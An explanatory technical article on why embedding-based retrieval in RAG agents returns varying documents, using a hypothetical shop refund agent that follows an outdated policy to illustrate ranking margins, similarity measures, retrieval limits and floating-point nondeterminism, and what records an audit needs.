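# Embedding-based retrieval in RAG systems: why the retrieved documents vary, and what records an audit of an agent needs

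## How an agent finds the documents it works from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection, picks passages, and gives them to a language model together with the question before the model writes its answer. Companies use RAG so that a general-purpose model can answer from their own manuals, contracts and policies, which were not in its training data. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They hoped to ease two known weaknesses of language models: the information in a model was hard to update, and the source of an answer was hard to identify.

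An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a search function, a customer database or a payment system. This lets it take actions as well as write text. Many agents use RAG to find the rules they are supposed to follow, so anyone who wants to explain what such an agent did needs to know which documents it was working from.

### A refund on day 45

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that decides refund requests. The agent's instructions contain no refund rules, so it has to search the shop's help collection for them. Four pages in that collection matter here. The 2026 refund policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. It replaced the 2024 policy, which allowed 60 days, but nobody took the old page down. The other two pages cover how to start a return and shipping times. A customer asks for a refund 45 days after buying something. The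 agent searches the collection, reads what it finds, and approves the request, and the shop pays the refund. A month later, someone in the finance department asks why the agent approved it.

The 2024 policy would explain the approval, but the shop can't tell from the refund alone what happened. The search may have returned the 2024 policy and missed the 2026 one. It may have returned both, and the model followed the wrong one. Or it may have returned only the 2026 policy, and the model misread it. The shop would fix each of these problems differently.

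Untidy collections like the invented shop's are common. Sayyad (2026), in *Companies can build RAG in days*, lists contradictory and outdated documents among the first problems a team meets when it connects a RAG demonstration to real company data. The agent's job also closely resembles the one in the banking part of *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a public benchmark for customer-service agents. There, the agent talks to a simulated bank customer and must find the bank's rules among 698 documents. One document, a protocol for customers who want to cancel a credit card, requires the agent to check eligibility and any history of abuse before making an offer. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that the agent receives no business rules at the start and must search even to discover which tools it has.

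*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's original results for five models. The best agent that had to search for documents itself, GPT-5.2, solved 25.52% of tasks on a single attempt. When the testers gave the models the right documents, the best score was 39.69%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Because the two scores come from different models, the gap between them does not cleanly measure how much searching lowers the score. Stronger models have also appeared since. The higher score is still more useful for an audit, because it shows that even the best of the five models failed about three in five tasks when it had the right documents. The finance department could therefore confirm that the agent had found the 2026 policy and still not know why the refund was issued.

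### From documents to passages to context

Long before any customer writes in, a program cuts each document into passages, which engineers also call chunks. A passage is the unit that the system stores, ranks and returns.

Builders split documents in different ways. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) used a conventional RAG system for comparison, with pieces of 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a 20% overlap between neighbours, so that a sentence at a boundary has some chance of staying whole. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) describes a production system that splits at division, section and chapter headings before it makes finer cuts. Where the cuts fall matters because the search returns only passages, not whole documents. If a cut falls between the heading "Refund policy 2024" and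 the sentence that grants 60 days, the passage containing that sentence no longer shows the year.

Next, an embedding model, usually a neural network separate from the language model and much smaller, converts each passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers also called a vector. The embeddings in *Keyword search is all you need* have 1,024 numbers, and those in the production system of *When More Documents Hurt RAG* have 3,072. The embedding model is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so "money back" and "refund" should have similar embeddings even though they share no words. The system stores the embeddings in an index, a data structure built for searching them.

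When a query arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too. The index then returns the k passages whose vectors score as most similar to the query's, called the top-k. This number is small; Lewis and colleagues used five or ten passages per query in training. Comparing the query with every passage takes too long in a very large collection, so many systems use approximate search, which inspects only part of the index and may miss some of the nearest passages. Lewis and colleagues searched Wikipedia this way.

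Some systems add a reranker, a second model that rescores and reorders the passages returned by the first search. The embedding model processes each passage before the query arrives, whereas a reranker typically processes the query and the passage together and can detect finer distinctions, such as which of two policies is in force. A reranker is too slow to run on every passage, so it receives only those the first search returned and cannot recover any that the search missed.

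Finally, the software places some or all of the passages in the model's context, the text the model processes to produce its output. The context also holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic calls choosing and maintaining these contents "context engineering". Because space is limited, the software may drop or shorten passages, so what the model receives can differ from what the index returned.

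### What changes when an agent does the searching

In the simplest form of RAG, the user's question is the query, the search runs once, and the model answers. An agent writes its own queries. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model decides what to search for, how many queries to issue, and whether the results are good enough or it should search again. In the paper's experiments, the agent also chose k, the number of results a search returns.

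The shop's agent might first search for "refund 45 days after purchase" and get the pages on starting a return and on shipping times. It might then search for "refund eligibility period" and get a policy. The customer typed neither query, so someone who has only the customer's message can't tell what the agent searched for or how many times.

The harness, meaning the software that runs the loop and passes tool results to the model, matters too. Sen and colleagues compared two ways of delivering search results, using 116 questions about long chat histories. The harness either put the results straight into the context or wrote them to a file that the agent then had to open or search. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness and the same collection and search tool, accuracy with keyword search fell from 93.1% under direct delivery to 55.2% under delivery by file. Sen and colleagues suspect that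 the agent handled the extra steps unreliably, which is plausible, but they did not trace individual runs to check. When results are delivered by file, a log of what the search tool returned may list a page that the model never opened.

Working agents get less freedom than the research literature might suggest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who had built 86 deployed systems, carried out between April and November 2025. Nine of the 20 teams used retrieval, either letting the agent search through tool calls or configuring retrieval at each step of a long pipeline. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a human intervened. The interviewed teams restricted customer-facing agents especially tightly, tying retrieval to particular document stores and requiring human approval at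 critical steps. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and practice in this field can change a lot in a year. Still, a shop that let its agent pay refunds without human approval was taking more risk than most did in late 2025.

### Keyword search and reading files directly

An agent can also search without embeddings. The standard keyword method, BM25, ranks texts by how often the query's words occur in them and gives rare words more weight. A simpler tool is grep, a command that finds every line matching a pattern. An agent with access to a command line can run grep and choose which files to open. Hybrid search combines keyword and embedding search and merges the results. The production system in *When More Documents Hurt RAG* runs both searches in parallel and, when both find the same passage, keeps the embedding search's copy.

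Much of the enthusiasm for keyword search comes from people who build coding agents. In jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)* (2025), Colin Flaherty, formerly of the coding-tool company Augment, discusses an agent that used grep to reach the top of a software-engineering benchmark. hamel.dev's *Is RAG dead?* argues that coding assistants still retrieve, but by other means, and that "RAG" no longer has a shared definition.

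The evidence on whether grep or embedding search works better for ordinary documents is mixed. When Sen and colleagues delivered results straight into the context, grep beat embedding search in all ten pairings of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When they delivered results by file, embedding search did better in five of the ten. Results also differed between their two experiments for what looks like the same set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 in the researchers' own harness scored 93.1% with grep and 83.6% with embeddings in the first experiment, but 89.7% and 92.2% in the second. That harness also opened each episode with the 15 best results of an embedding search, so even its grep runs may have benefited from embeddings. Sen and colleagues do not claim that grep is better in general, and they note that questions about chat histories often depend on an exact date or phrase, which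 suits grep.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark built around enterprise documents, gave agents both kinds of tool. Its better version of embedding search uses contextual embeddings, which typically add a short description of the surrounding document to each passage before embedding it. This would add the missing year to the 60-day passage. This version came within 12% of file search on average, and agents that had both tools did 15% better than agents with contextual embeddings alone. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) gives its agent only keyword search with phrases and Boolean operators, partly to avoid embedding a whole collection, but it acknowledges that adding embeddings may help when the evidence is hard to find by exact wording.

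Nobody seems to have counted how many agents search by embedding, so the evidence is indirect. Sen and colleagues call embedding search the default in most RAG systems. *Bases de datos vectoriales para RAG*, from IBM, which sells vector databases, agrees that most implementations rely on it but says RAG does not strictly need it. In Elastic's *The State of Search & AI 2026* (2026), 82% of respondents used keyword search, 52% hybrid search and 39% semantic search, which in practice usually means embeddings. But Elastic, itself a search vendor, sponsored that survey, and it covers company search of every kind. A reposted VentureBeat article, *57% of enterprises have watched AI agents be confidently wrong*, covers agents specifically. In its June 2026 survey of 101 enterprises, 38% named retrieval over documents as the default way their agents get business context, but the figure does not separate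 embeddings from keywords. TechTarget's *Hybrid search demands reshape retrieval frameworks for AI* describes hybrid search as the baseline for database buyers. Most likely, embedding search remains common where agents work from policies and manuals, increasingly alongside keyword search, and coding agents are the main exception.

With keyword search, the shop would not need an embedding model, but the 2024 policy would still be in the collection. The results would also depend heavily on the agent's choice of words. If the agent runs grep for "refund window" and the 2026 policy uses "return period" instead, grep will miss that policy.

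### Repeatability, drift and wording sensitivity

The person in finance would naturally run the search again and look at what comes back. The result is hard to interpret unless they distinguish three properties of a search that people often confuse.

Retrieval is repeatable if the same query on the same index returns the same list every time. For the shop, this includes whether the 2024 policy would have appeared both times if it had frozen everything on the day of the refund and run the agent's exact query twice.

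Drift is a change over time in the list a search returns, caused by changes to the collection, the index or the embedding model. Suppose an employee deleted the 2024 policy a week after the refund. Today's search may return the same list every time it is run, but that list cannot include the deleted policy.

Wording sensitivity is a change in the list of retrieved documents when someone phrases the same request differently. The person in finance types "what is our refund policy?", but the agent had earlier searched for "refund eligibility period". Both queries are meant to find the same rule, but they have different embeddings.

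Suppose the new search puts the 2026 policy at the top and leaves out the 2024 one. The search may not be repeatable, the collection may have changed during the month, or different wording in the query may have changed the results. The agent may also have seen exactly this list and approved the refund anyway. To find out which happened, the person in finance needs the agent's query, the list it got back and the index as it stood that day. The shop has these only if it stored them at the time.

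## How passages are ranked by similarity

The search scores every passage in the shop's index against the agent's query and returns the k highest-scoring passages. Even a small disturbance might change which passages are returned if the last one returned and the first one left out have nearly equal scores, but not if the gap between them is wide. The person in finance therefore needs to know what the scores measure and how close those two were.

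### Training a model to put questions near their answers

Builders train an embedding model on related texts, typically a question and a passage that answers it. At each step, the model computes embeddings for a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that don't (the negatives). The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the question's similarity to the positive and lower its similarity to the negatives. This is called contrastive training, which *RzenEmbed* (2025) describes as pulling the question and its positive together while pushing the negatives away. After enough steps, the model tends to place a new question's embedding near the embeddings of passages like those that answered similar questions in the training data.

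The usual recipe minimises a number called the InfoNCE loss, which *GRACE* (2025) writes out for cosine similarity. If s⁺ is the question's similarity to its positive, and s₁ to sₘ are its similarities to m negatives, then

loss = −log( exp(s⁺/T) / [exp(s⁺/T) + exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₘ/T)] )

The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. The temperature, T, controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), which describes a family of text embedding models, uses T = 0.02. At that setting, a passage that scores 0.1 higher than another gets exp(0.1/0.02) ≈ 148 times the weight. Once the positive scores a few tenths higher than every negative, the loss is almost zero and the example barely changes the model.

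The choice of negatives matters a lot. The ones that take the least computation are already in memory. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that a program processing a batch of B question-answer pairs can treat the other B − 1 answers as negatives for each question. Larger batches generally help. In a narrow field, though, one of those other answers may well answer the question too, and training then moves a correct passage away from the question.

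Most negatives chosen this way are also too easy, since the model learns little about a question on mortgage rates from a page about shipping. Builders therefore look for hard negatives, which are wrong passages that closely resemble the question. *Giga-Embeddings* adds them in the second of its three training stages, after broad contrastive training and before a final mix of tasks such as classification and clustering. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which trains models to find images of document pages, uses another embedding model to find the wrong pages most similar to each query. It keeps only pages that score below 95% of the positive's score, because a higher-scoring page may be an unlabelled correct answer.

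### Dot product and cosine

The dot product of two embeddings x and y multiplies their numbers position by position and adds the results:

x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

where d, the dimension, is how many numbers each embedding has. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, x·y / (|x| |y|). It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

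The length of the query vector scales every passage's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Dot product and cosine therefore rank passages identically if all the passage vectors have the same length, but can rank them differently otherwise. Suppose the query vector has length 1, passage A has length 1 and cosine 0.9, and passage B has length 2 and cosine 0.6. Cosine ranks A first, but dot product ranks B first, with a score of 1.2 against 0.9 for A.

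Most builders avoid the problem by normalising the embeddings, or scaling each one to length 1. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that nearly all leading retrieval models use these unit vectors. For unit vectors, straight-line distance also ranks passages in the same order as the dot product and cosine similarity. Bouhsine (2026) proves this in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* from the identity |x − y|² = 2 − 2x·y.

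Normalising after training can do harm, however. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied the linear models that recommender systems use, which give each user and each item a vector. One common way of training these models fixes only the dot products between users and items. Multiplying every user's second number by 10 and dividing every item's second number by 10 therefore leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the cosines between items. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but the division moves them to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Both sets of vectors meet the training objective equally well. Steck and colleagues also studied a second way of training, which does not allow this rescaling. They expect similar trouble in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear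 models.

Bouhsine accepts the result but attributes it to the training rather than to cosine. If the training uses unit vectors, the rescaling is no longer possible, because it would change their lengths. (The proof doesn't cover the case where stretching one number in each vector and shrinking another leaves every length unchanged, though a large and varied collection would rule that out.) Bouhsine's argument is reassuring for text search, since contrastive losses such as the one in *GRACE* already use cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) is more cautious and offers a way to check whether cosine is reliable for a particular model. The warning from Steck and colleagues matters most when a system uses cosine to rank embeddings trained on raw dot products.

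### The refund search in two dimensions

Suppose each of the shop's embeddings had only two numbers and a length of 1. Each embedding would then be an arrow from the centre of a circle to its edge, fully described by its angle. Each of the four help pages is a single passage. The agent's query points along 0 degrees, and a passage's score is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the query's. The last column shows the effect of turning the query 1 degree towards the 2026 policy.

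| Passage | Angle | Score with query at 0° | Score with query at 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to start a return | 10° | 0.9848 | 0.9877 |
| 2024 policy (60 days) | −24.8° | 0.9078 | 0.9003 |
| 2026 policy (30 days) | 25° | 0.9063 | 0.9135 |
| Shipping times | 70° | 0.3420 | 0.3584 |

With k = 2, the original query returns the page on starting a return and the 2024 policy. It misses the 2026 policy by 0.0015. An agent with this list would find only a 60-day limit, and a customer on day 45 is within it. After the turn, the 2026 policy takes second place and the 2024 policy drops out, so the agent would have good reason to refuse the return.

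The shop could have made its list of retrieved passages far more stable by setting k to 3. The third passage scores 0.56 higher than the fourth, and the query would have to turn 22.6 degrees towards the shipping page before that page displaced the 2024 policy. With k at 3, both policies would reach the model, which would still have to choose between them.

### How far a query can move before the list changes

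The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let q be the query and let a and b be two passages. The margin of a over b is

q·a − q·b = q·(a − b)

If the query moves to q', the new margin is q'·(a − b). Subtracting the old margin from the new one gives the change:

(q' − q)·(a − b)

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the margin changes by at most |q' − q| × |a − b|. Passage a is certain to stay ahead of b if the query moves by less than the margin divided by |a − b|.

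In the refund example, a is the 2024 policy, b is the 2026 policy, and the distance between them is 0.842. Turning the query by 1 degree moves its tip by 0.01745, so the margin can change by at most 0.01745 × 0.842 = 0.0147. It changes by almost exactly that amount, from +0.0015 to −0.0132, because the query moves nearly straight from one policy towards the other. The safe distance is only 0.00147 / 0.842, or about 0.00175, so a turn of just over a tenth of a degree would have been enough to reverse the ranking.

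For the whole top-k to be guaranteed to stay the same, the query must move less than the safe distance for every pair of one returned and one omitted passage. Checking only the last passage returned against the first one omitted may not be enough, because another pair might have a slightly larger margin but lie much further apart, and so have a smaller safe distance. If all embeddings have length 1, no two passages can be more than 2 apart, so a movement smaller than half the narrowest margin is always safe.

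The direction of the movement also matters, because moving the query at right angles to a − b doesn't change the margin. In 1,024 dimensions, a random movement typically has only about 1/32 of its length along any given a − b. The bound therefore overstates the likely effect of random disturbances, such as the rounding differences that can arise when the same model runs on different hardware. It may be closer to the effect of rephrasing a query, which can shift the meaning in one particular direction.

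The toy example unrealistically places the two policies almost 50 degrees apart. Two versions of one page share most of their wording, so their real embeddings would probably lie close together. If they were only 0.05 apart, it would take a turn of about 1.7 degrees to erase the margin of 0.0015. But passages that close together tend to have smaller margins, so a near-tie remains likely.

Passage vectors can also change, for instance when the shop re-embeds its collection with different settings. If the query vector has unit length, changing a passage's vector from a to a' changes its score by at most |a' − a|.

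Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, judge embeddings by how wide a gap they leave between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. A search can return exactly the right documents even if every relevant one scores just above some threshold and every irrelevant one just below it. They call such an arrangement too brittle to be useful, because a trivial edit to a document could push its score across the threshold.

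### Measuring how much two lists differ

*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and colleagues, 2025) presents ReproRAG, a testing tool that uses several standard measures of how much results differ between two runs of a search. The measures compare different things, so the same two lists of results can be very similar by one measure and very different by another.

Exact match is the strictest measure of agreement between an old and a new list of retrieved passages. It is 1 if both lists contain the same passages in the same order and 0 otherwise, and its average over many queries is the fraction of queries whose lists match exactly. Jaccard similarity ignores order and divides the number of shared passages by the number of distinct passages in the two lists combined. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared passages by the length of the shorter list.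 When both lists have k passages, it is the share of passages in the old list that also appear in the new one.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the passages they share. If C is the number of pairs of shared passages that are in the same order in both lists, and D is the number in the opposite order, tau is (C − D) / (C + D). It runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for complete reversal.

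The table applies these measures to the refund search before and after the 1-degree turn.

| Measure | Top-2 lists | Full lists of four |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1/3 | 1 |
| Overlap coefficient | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | undefined | 0.67 |

The top-2 lists share one of three distinct passages, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. One of the two original passages remains, so the overlap is 1/2. Tau is undefined because a single shared passage forms no pairs. The full lists contain the same four passages, which form six pairs. Five pairs keep their order and one, the two policies, is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6.

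Rank-biased overlap combines membership and order, and gives the top of the list more weight. It computes the share of passages in common among the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor p at each step:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

where A₁ is the share at depth one, A₂ at depth two, and p lies between 0 and 1. For the full refund lists the shares are 1, 1/2, 1 and 1. If the swap had happened between first and second place instead, they would have been 0, 1, 1 and 1. Rank-biased overlap would then be lower, while tau would still be 0.67.

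These differences matter when comparing published figures. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.5 have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33, so the same results look less stable in a study that reports Jaccard than in one that reports overlap. Tau can be 1 even when half the original passages have disappeared, because it is calculated only from passages that appear in both lists. All of these measures also treat passages alike, so an overlap of 0.5 could mean that the shop's search lost the rule that decides the refund or a page about parcel sizes.

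### Sets of passages that no query can return

The circle also illustrates a limit of embedding search. Suppose the shop sets k to 2 and wants to retrieve exactly the two policies so that the agent can compare them. No query can do this, because the page on starting a return lies between the policies on one side of the circle and the shipping page lies between them on the other. One of these other two pages always ranks above at least one of the policies. A query can return only four of the six possible pairs of pages.

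More dimensions loosen this restriction, and Weller and colleagues asked how many a search needs. They imagine a collection of n documents in which every possible set of k must be the top-k for some query, with every returned document scoring at least 2γ above every omitted one. Take two different sets. Some document i belongs only to the first and some document j only to the second. The query for the first set must favour i over j by 2γ, and the query for the second must do the reverse, which forces the two query vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of unit vectors can keep that distance from one another, and the number of possible sets, C(n, k), cannot exceed it. This yields

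C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With a gap of 0.2, embeddings of a million documents need at least 12 dimensions to make every set of two retrievable, 52 for every set of ten, and 3,296 for every set of a thousand. Current embeddings often have between 1,000 and 4,000 dimensions, far above the minimum for an agent that reads five or ten passages at a time.

The larger figures also overstate the problem. Bangachev and colleagues show that the widest achievable gap shrinks roughly as 1/√k, however many dimensions the embeddings have. For sets of a hundred, that is about 0.1, half the gap that Weller and colleagues assume, so no number of dimensions could meet their requirement. Bangachev and colleagues also prove that embeddings can come close to the widest gap with a number of dimensions that grows only with k times the logarithm of the collection's size. If any gap counts, however small, an older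 result that Weller and colleagues cite shows that about 2k dimensions are enough for a collection of any size. However, the scores may then need unlimited precision, which would make the search too unstable to use.

Real models do much worse than the bound. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, with 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two correct answers, drawn from the same 46 people in almost every possible pairing. The best single-vector model they tested retrieved only 18.9% of the correct documents in its top 100, and Google's Gemini embedding model retrieved 10.0%. The keyword method BM25 retrieved 93.6%. But in a version with only the 46 relevant people, replacing the liked items with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

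Weller and colleagues solved the 46-person version of LIMIT perfectly with only 12 dimensions when they dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly. Embedding models with thousands of dimensions still failed on it, so the results don't show that embeddings are too small. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues traced the problem to the query vectors. They kept the document embeddings of 20 test collections fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best possible query vector for each question. A query vector succeeds if it meets the margin condition, meaning that q·(a − b) is positive for every relevant document a and irrelevant document b. On nearly all the collections, the best query vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the relevant documents, while those the embedding models produced rarely retrieved 50%.

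Extra training did not close the gap. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B until it answered every training question perfectly, but it then retrieved 6.8% of the correct documents for new questions. A multi-vector model, which keeps a separate vector for each token of a text, reached 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues also prove, by constructing an artificial example, that there are tasks a small network could solve but a broad class of training methods could not learn in a reasonable time. Ordinary refund questions may not be among them. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some families of queries and documents, single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings stay manageable.

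The practical risk for the shop is that the embedding model places the query slightly wrong. Some query vector would rank the 2026 policy first in the shop's collection, but the model may not produce that vector from the words the agent typed.

### Similar is not the same as relevant, true or current

A high score means that the embedding model places two texts close together. The shop needs passages that are relevant (they help to answer the question), true, current (still in force) and authoritative (from someone entitled to set the rule). Contrastive training targets relevance, as the people who assembled the training pairs understood it, but nothing in the loss function represents whether a passage is true, current or authoritative.

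Even relevance rankings become unreliable when one small word reverses the meaning. *NevIR*, a benchmark from 2023, pairs documents that differ only in a negation, such as one saying a box is locked and one saying it is unlocked. Each document has its own question, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. *NevIR* reports that rerankers that read the question and document together did only slightly better than that, and every other type of model did worse.

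A model can score below chance because it gets a pair right only if the margin, q·(a − b), is positive for one question and negative for the other. If the model gives the two questions nearly identical embeddings, the same document will usually rank higher for both, and the model scores zero on that pair.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models handle negation better, including single-vector models. General-purpose language models that reorder a whole list of documents did best, though they still fell short of people. Models that the study trained on one negation benchmark mostly failed to generalize to another. The language models tested included GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the best current rerankers may well do better. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) still treats the problem as serious in biomedical search, where a passage about the right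 drug and disease may contradict the claim being checked. To find contradicting evidence, it uses keyword search and a list of 23 negation patterns, because exact matching often preserves phrases like "no evidence of" better than embedding does.

Numbers cause a similar problem. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical detail. Their example is a company whose market share grew by 2% in one sentence and by 20% in another. Likewise, one of the shop's policies allows 30 days and the other allows 60.

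Direct tests of how embedding models rank two versions of one rule are hard to find, so this explanation of the shop's case is inferred from how the models work. The embedding of the 2024 policy depends only on the passage's text and the model that processed it. Neither changed when the shop adopted the 2026 policy, so the old page kept the same embedding and scored just as well as before against any given query. A query that mentions 2026 might favour the newer page if the year appears in the passage, but a query about the "refund eligibility period" contains nothing that favours either year.

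Hard negatives could in principle teach a model to tell versions apart, if builders supplied the outdated rule as a wrong answer. But the filtering that protects training from mislabelled passages may remove those examples. If the 2026 policy is the positive, with a score of 0.9063, a threshold of 95% of that score would discard any negative that scores 0.861 or more. It would discard the 2024 policy, which scores 0.9078, and two of the three other pages, leaving only the one on shipping times as a negative.

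Similarity also doesn't measure whether a passage is authoritative or true. If a customer posts "you can return anything within 60 days" in a help forum, and the shop indexes the forum, that sentence may outrank the official policy because it is phrased more like a question a customer would ask. The shop can store each passage's source, date and status next to its embedding, and exclude superseded or unofficial passages before ranking. This only works if someone marks the 2024 policy as superseded, and nobody at this shop had taken that policy down.

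## Whether the same search returns the same list

Suppose the shop had frozen its collection, index and software on the day of the refund, and the person in finance now reruns the agent's exact query. The new list should match the old one, but it could still differ if the embedding model converts the same words into a slightly different vector, or if the index returns different passages for the same vector.

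### Why the order of addition changes a vector

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which examines why language models answer the same prompt differently, reports that adding eight numbers whose true sum was zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

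Each number in an embedding comes from many long sums, so it contains many small rounding errors. Their size depends on the number format. FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, keeps about seven decimal digits. FP16 uses half the memory and keeps about three. BF16 is the same size as FP16 and covers a wider range of values, but keeps only two or three digits. TF32, which some graphics processors (GPUs) use for multiplication, has roughly the precision of FP16.

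Thinking Machines Lab says that the GPU's parallel cores, which people often blame for unrepeatable results, almost never cause them when a language model is producing text. Results could vary if each core added its share to the total as soon as it finished, because the order of addition would then change from run to run, but the company says modern software fixes that order with little loss of speed. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

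### How server load can change an embedding

The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does vary. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. This would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software may instead split each sum between several cores and add the partial totals at the end. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

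Thinking Machines Lab considers changing server load the main reason why language-model services give different outputs for the same request, even when they always choose the most probable next word. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests in the same batches, but an individual user can't arrange that or see how many other people are using the server.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs, or the batch size, can significantly change a language model's responses. *DiFR* (2025) lists the version of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, as another cause. It also points to models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Those parts have limited capacity, so one user's tokens can affect where another's go.

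Engineers can remove the batch effect with batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that language-model serving software has begun to adopt them. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a language model served with these kernels reproduced every text exactly when the testers reordered the requests, and ran about 4% slower. *DiFR* notes that exact reproduction is guaranteed only while the model, software and device stay the same.

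All this evidence concerns language models that write text. Embedding models use much the same operations, so their vectors should also vary, but normally only slightly, because the model produces each vector in a single pass. A language model writes one token at a time, so a rounding difference that changes an early token can change everything after it.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, measured the effect on two embedding models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the larger BGE-M3. They work for a company that sells software in this area, but have released their code and data. The table gives the largest change they found in any single number in an embedding.

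| What changed | Number format | Largest change in one number |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | FP32 | about 0.0000001 |
| Intel-type to ARM processor, MiniLM | FP32 | 0.00000019 |
| GPU to ordinary processor, MiniLM | FP32 | 0.00000043 |
| GPU to ordinary processor, BGE-M3 | FP32 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size, on a GPU | FP16 | about 0.0001 |
| Other texts in the batch, MiniLM | dynamic INT8 | up to 0.03 |

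Repeated runs with the same setup gave identical vectors. One of the two software packages tested also gave the same FP32 vectors at every batch size on one machine, though not on a different type of processor.

The figure in the last row is far larger than the others. Dynamic INT8 converts a model's internal values to 8-bit integers, using a scale set by the texts in the current batch. If one text produces an unusually large value, the scale gets coarser and the values for every text in the batch lose precision. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis repeated a run in batches of 32, they got the same vectors bit for bit, but with batches of 64, some numbers in the vectors changed by up to 0.03.

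They also report that embeddings from the two processor types differ by an angle of up to 0.04 degrees, which seems too high. A MiniLM embedding has 384 numbers, and if none of them changes by more than 0.00000019, the vector can't turn by more than about 0.0002 degrees. The larger figure probably comes from rounding in the cosine calculation.

### Reports from users of hosted models

A company that rents its embedding model from a provider controls neither the batch nor the hardware. The evidence that OpenAI's models return different vectors on repeated calls consists of anecdotes on OpenAI's user forum. In the thread *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a user reported that when they embedded the same eight-word title twice with text-embedding-3-small, the two vectors had a cosine of only 0.968 about a quarter of the time, an angle of some 14 degrees. Another user scored one question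 against one paragraph 100 times with the same model and got results between 0.82447 and 0.82457.

Rounding in a 32-bit or 16-bit format is unlikely to explain the first report. A more plausible explanation is that some servers ran a different version of the model or used a much coarser format, but the users had no way to check.

In an older thread, *Can text-embedding-ada-002 be made deterministic?*, one user guessed that 3 to 5% of texts got a different vector between runs. Another called 17 OpenAI models ten times each and found that only ada-002 varied. A third, who used ada-002 through Microsoft's Azure, saw documents move above and below a similarity threshold, as if the score depended on which server answered.

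Some users in that thread chose to store each text's embedding when they first computed it and reuse it whenever the same text came up again, which makes the vector repeat exactly. Rounding the numbers to fewer digits does not guarantee this, because a value close to a rounding boundary can still round up one time and down the next.

### Whether a small drift could swap the two policies

Wang and Tallent measured how much embeddings change when only the number format differs. They embedded the same texts with three models, BGE, E5 and Qwen, in four formats, each with and without the software settings that are supposed to make results deterministic. They ran each of the eight resulting configurations five times per model, and the vectors were identical across the five runs. The settings had no effect on the vectors, and switching them off typically cut running time by 10 to 15%.

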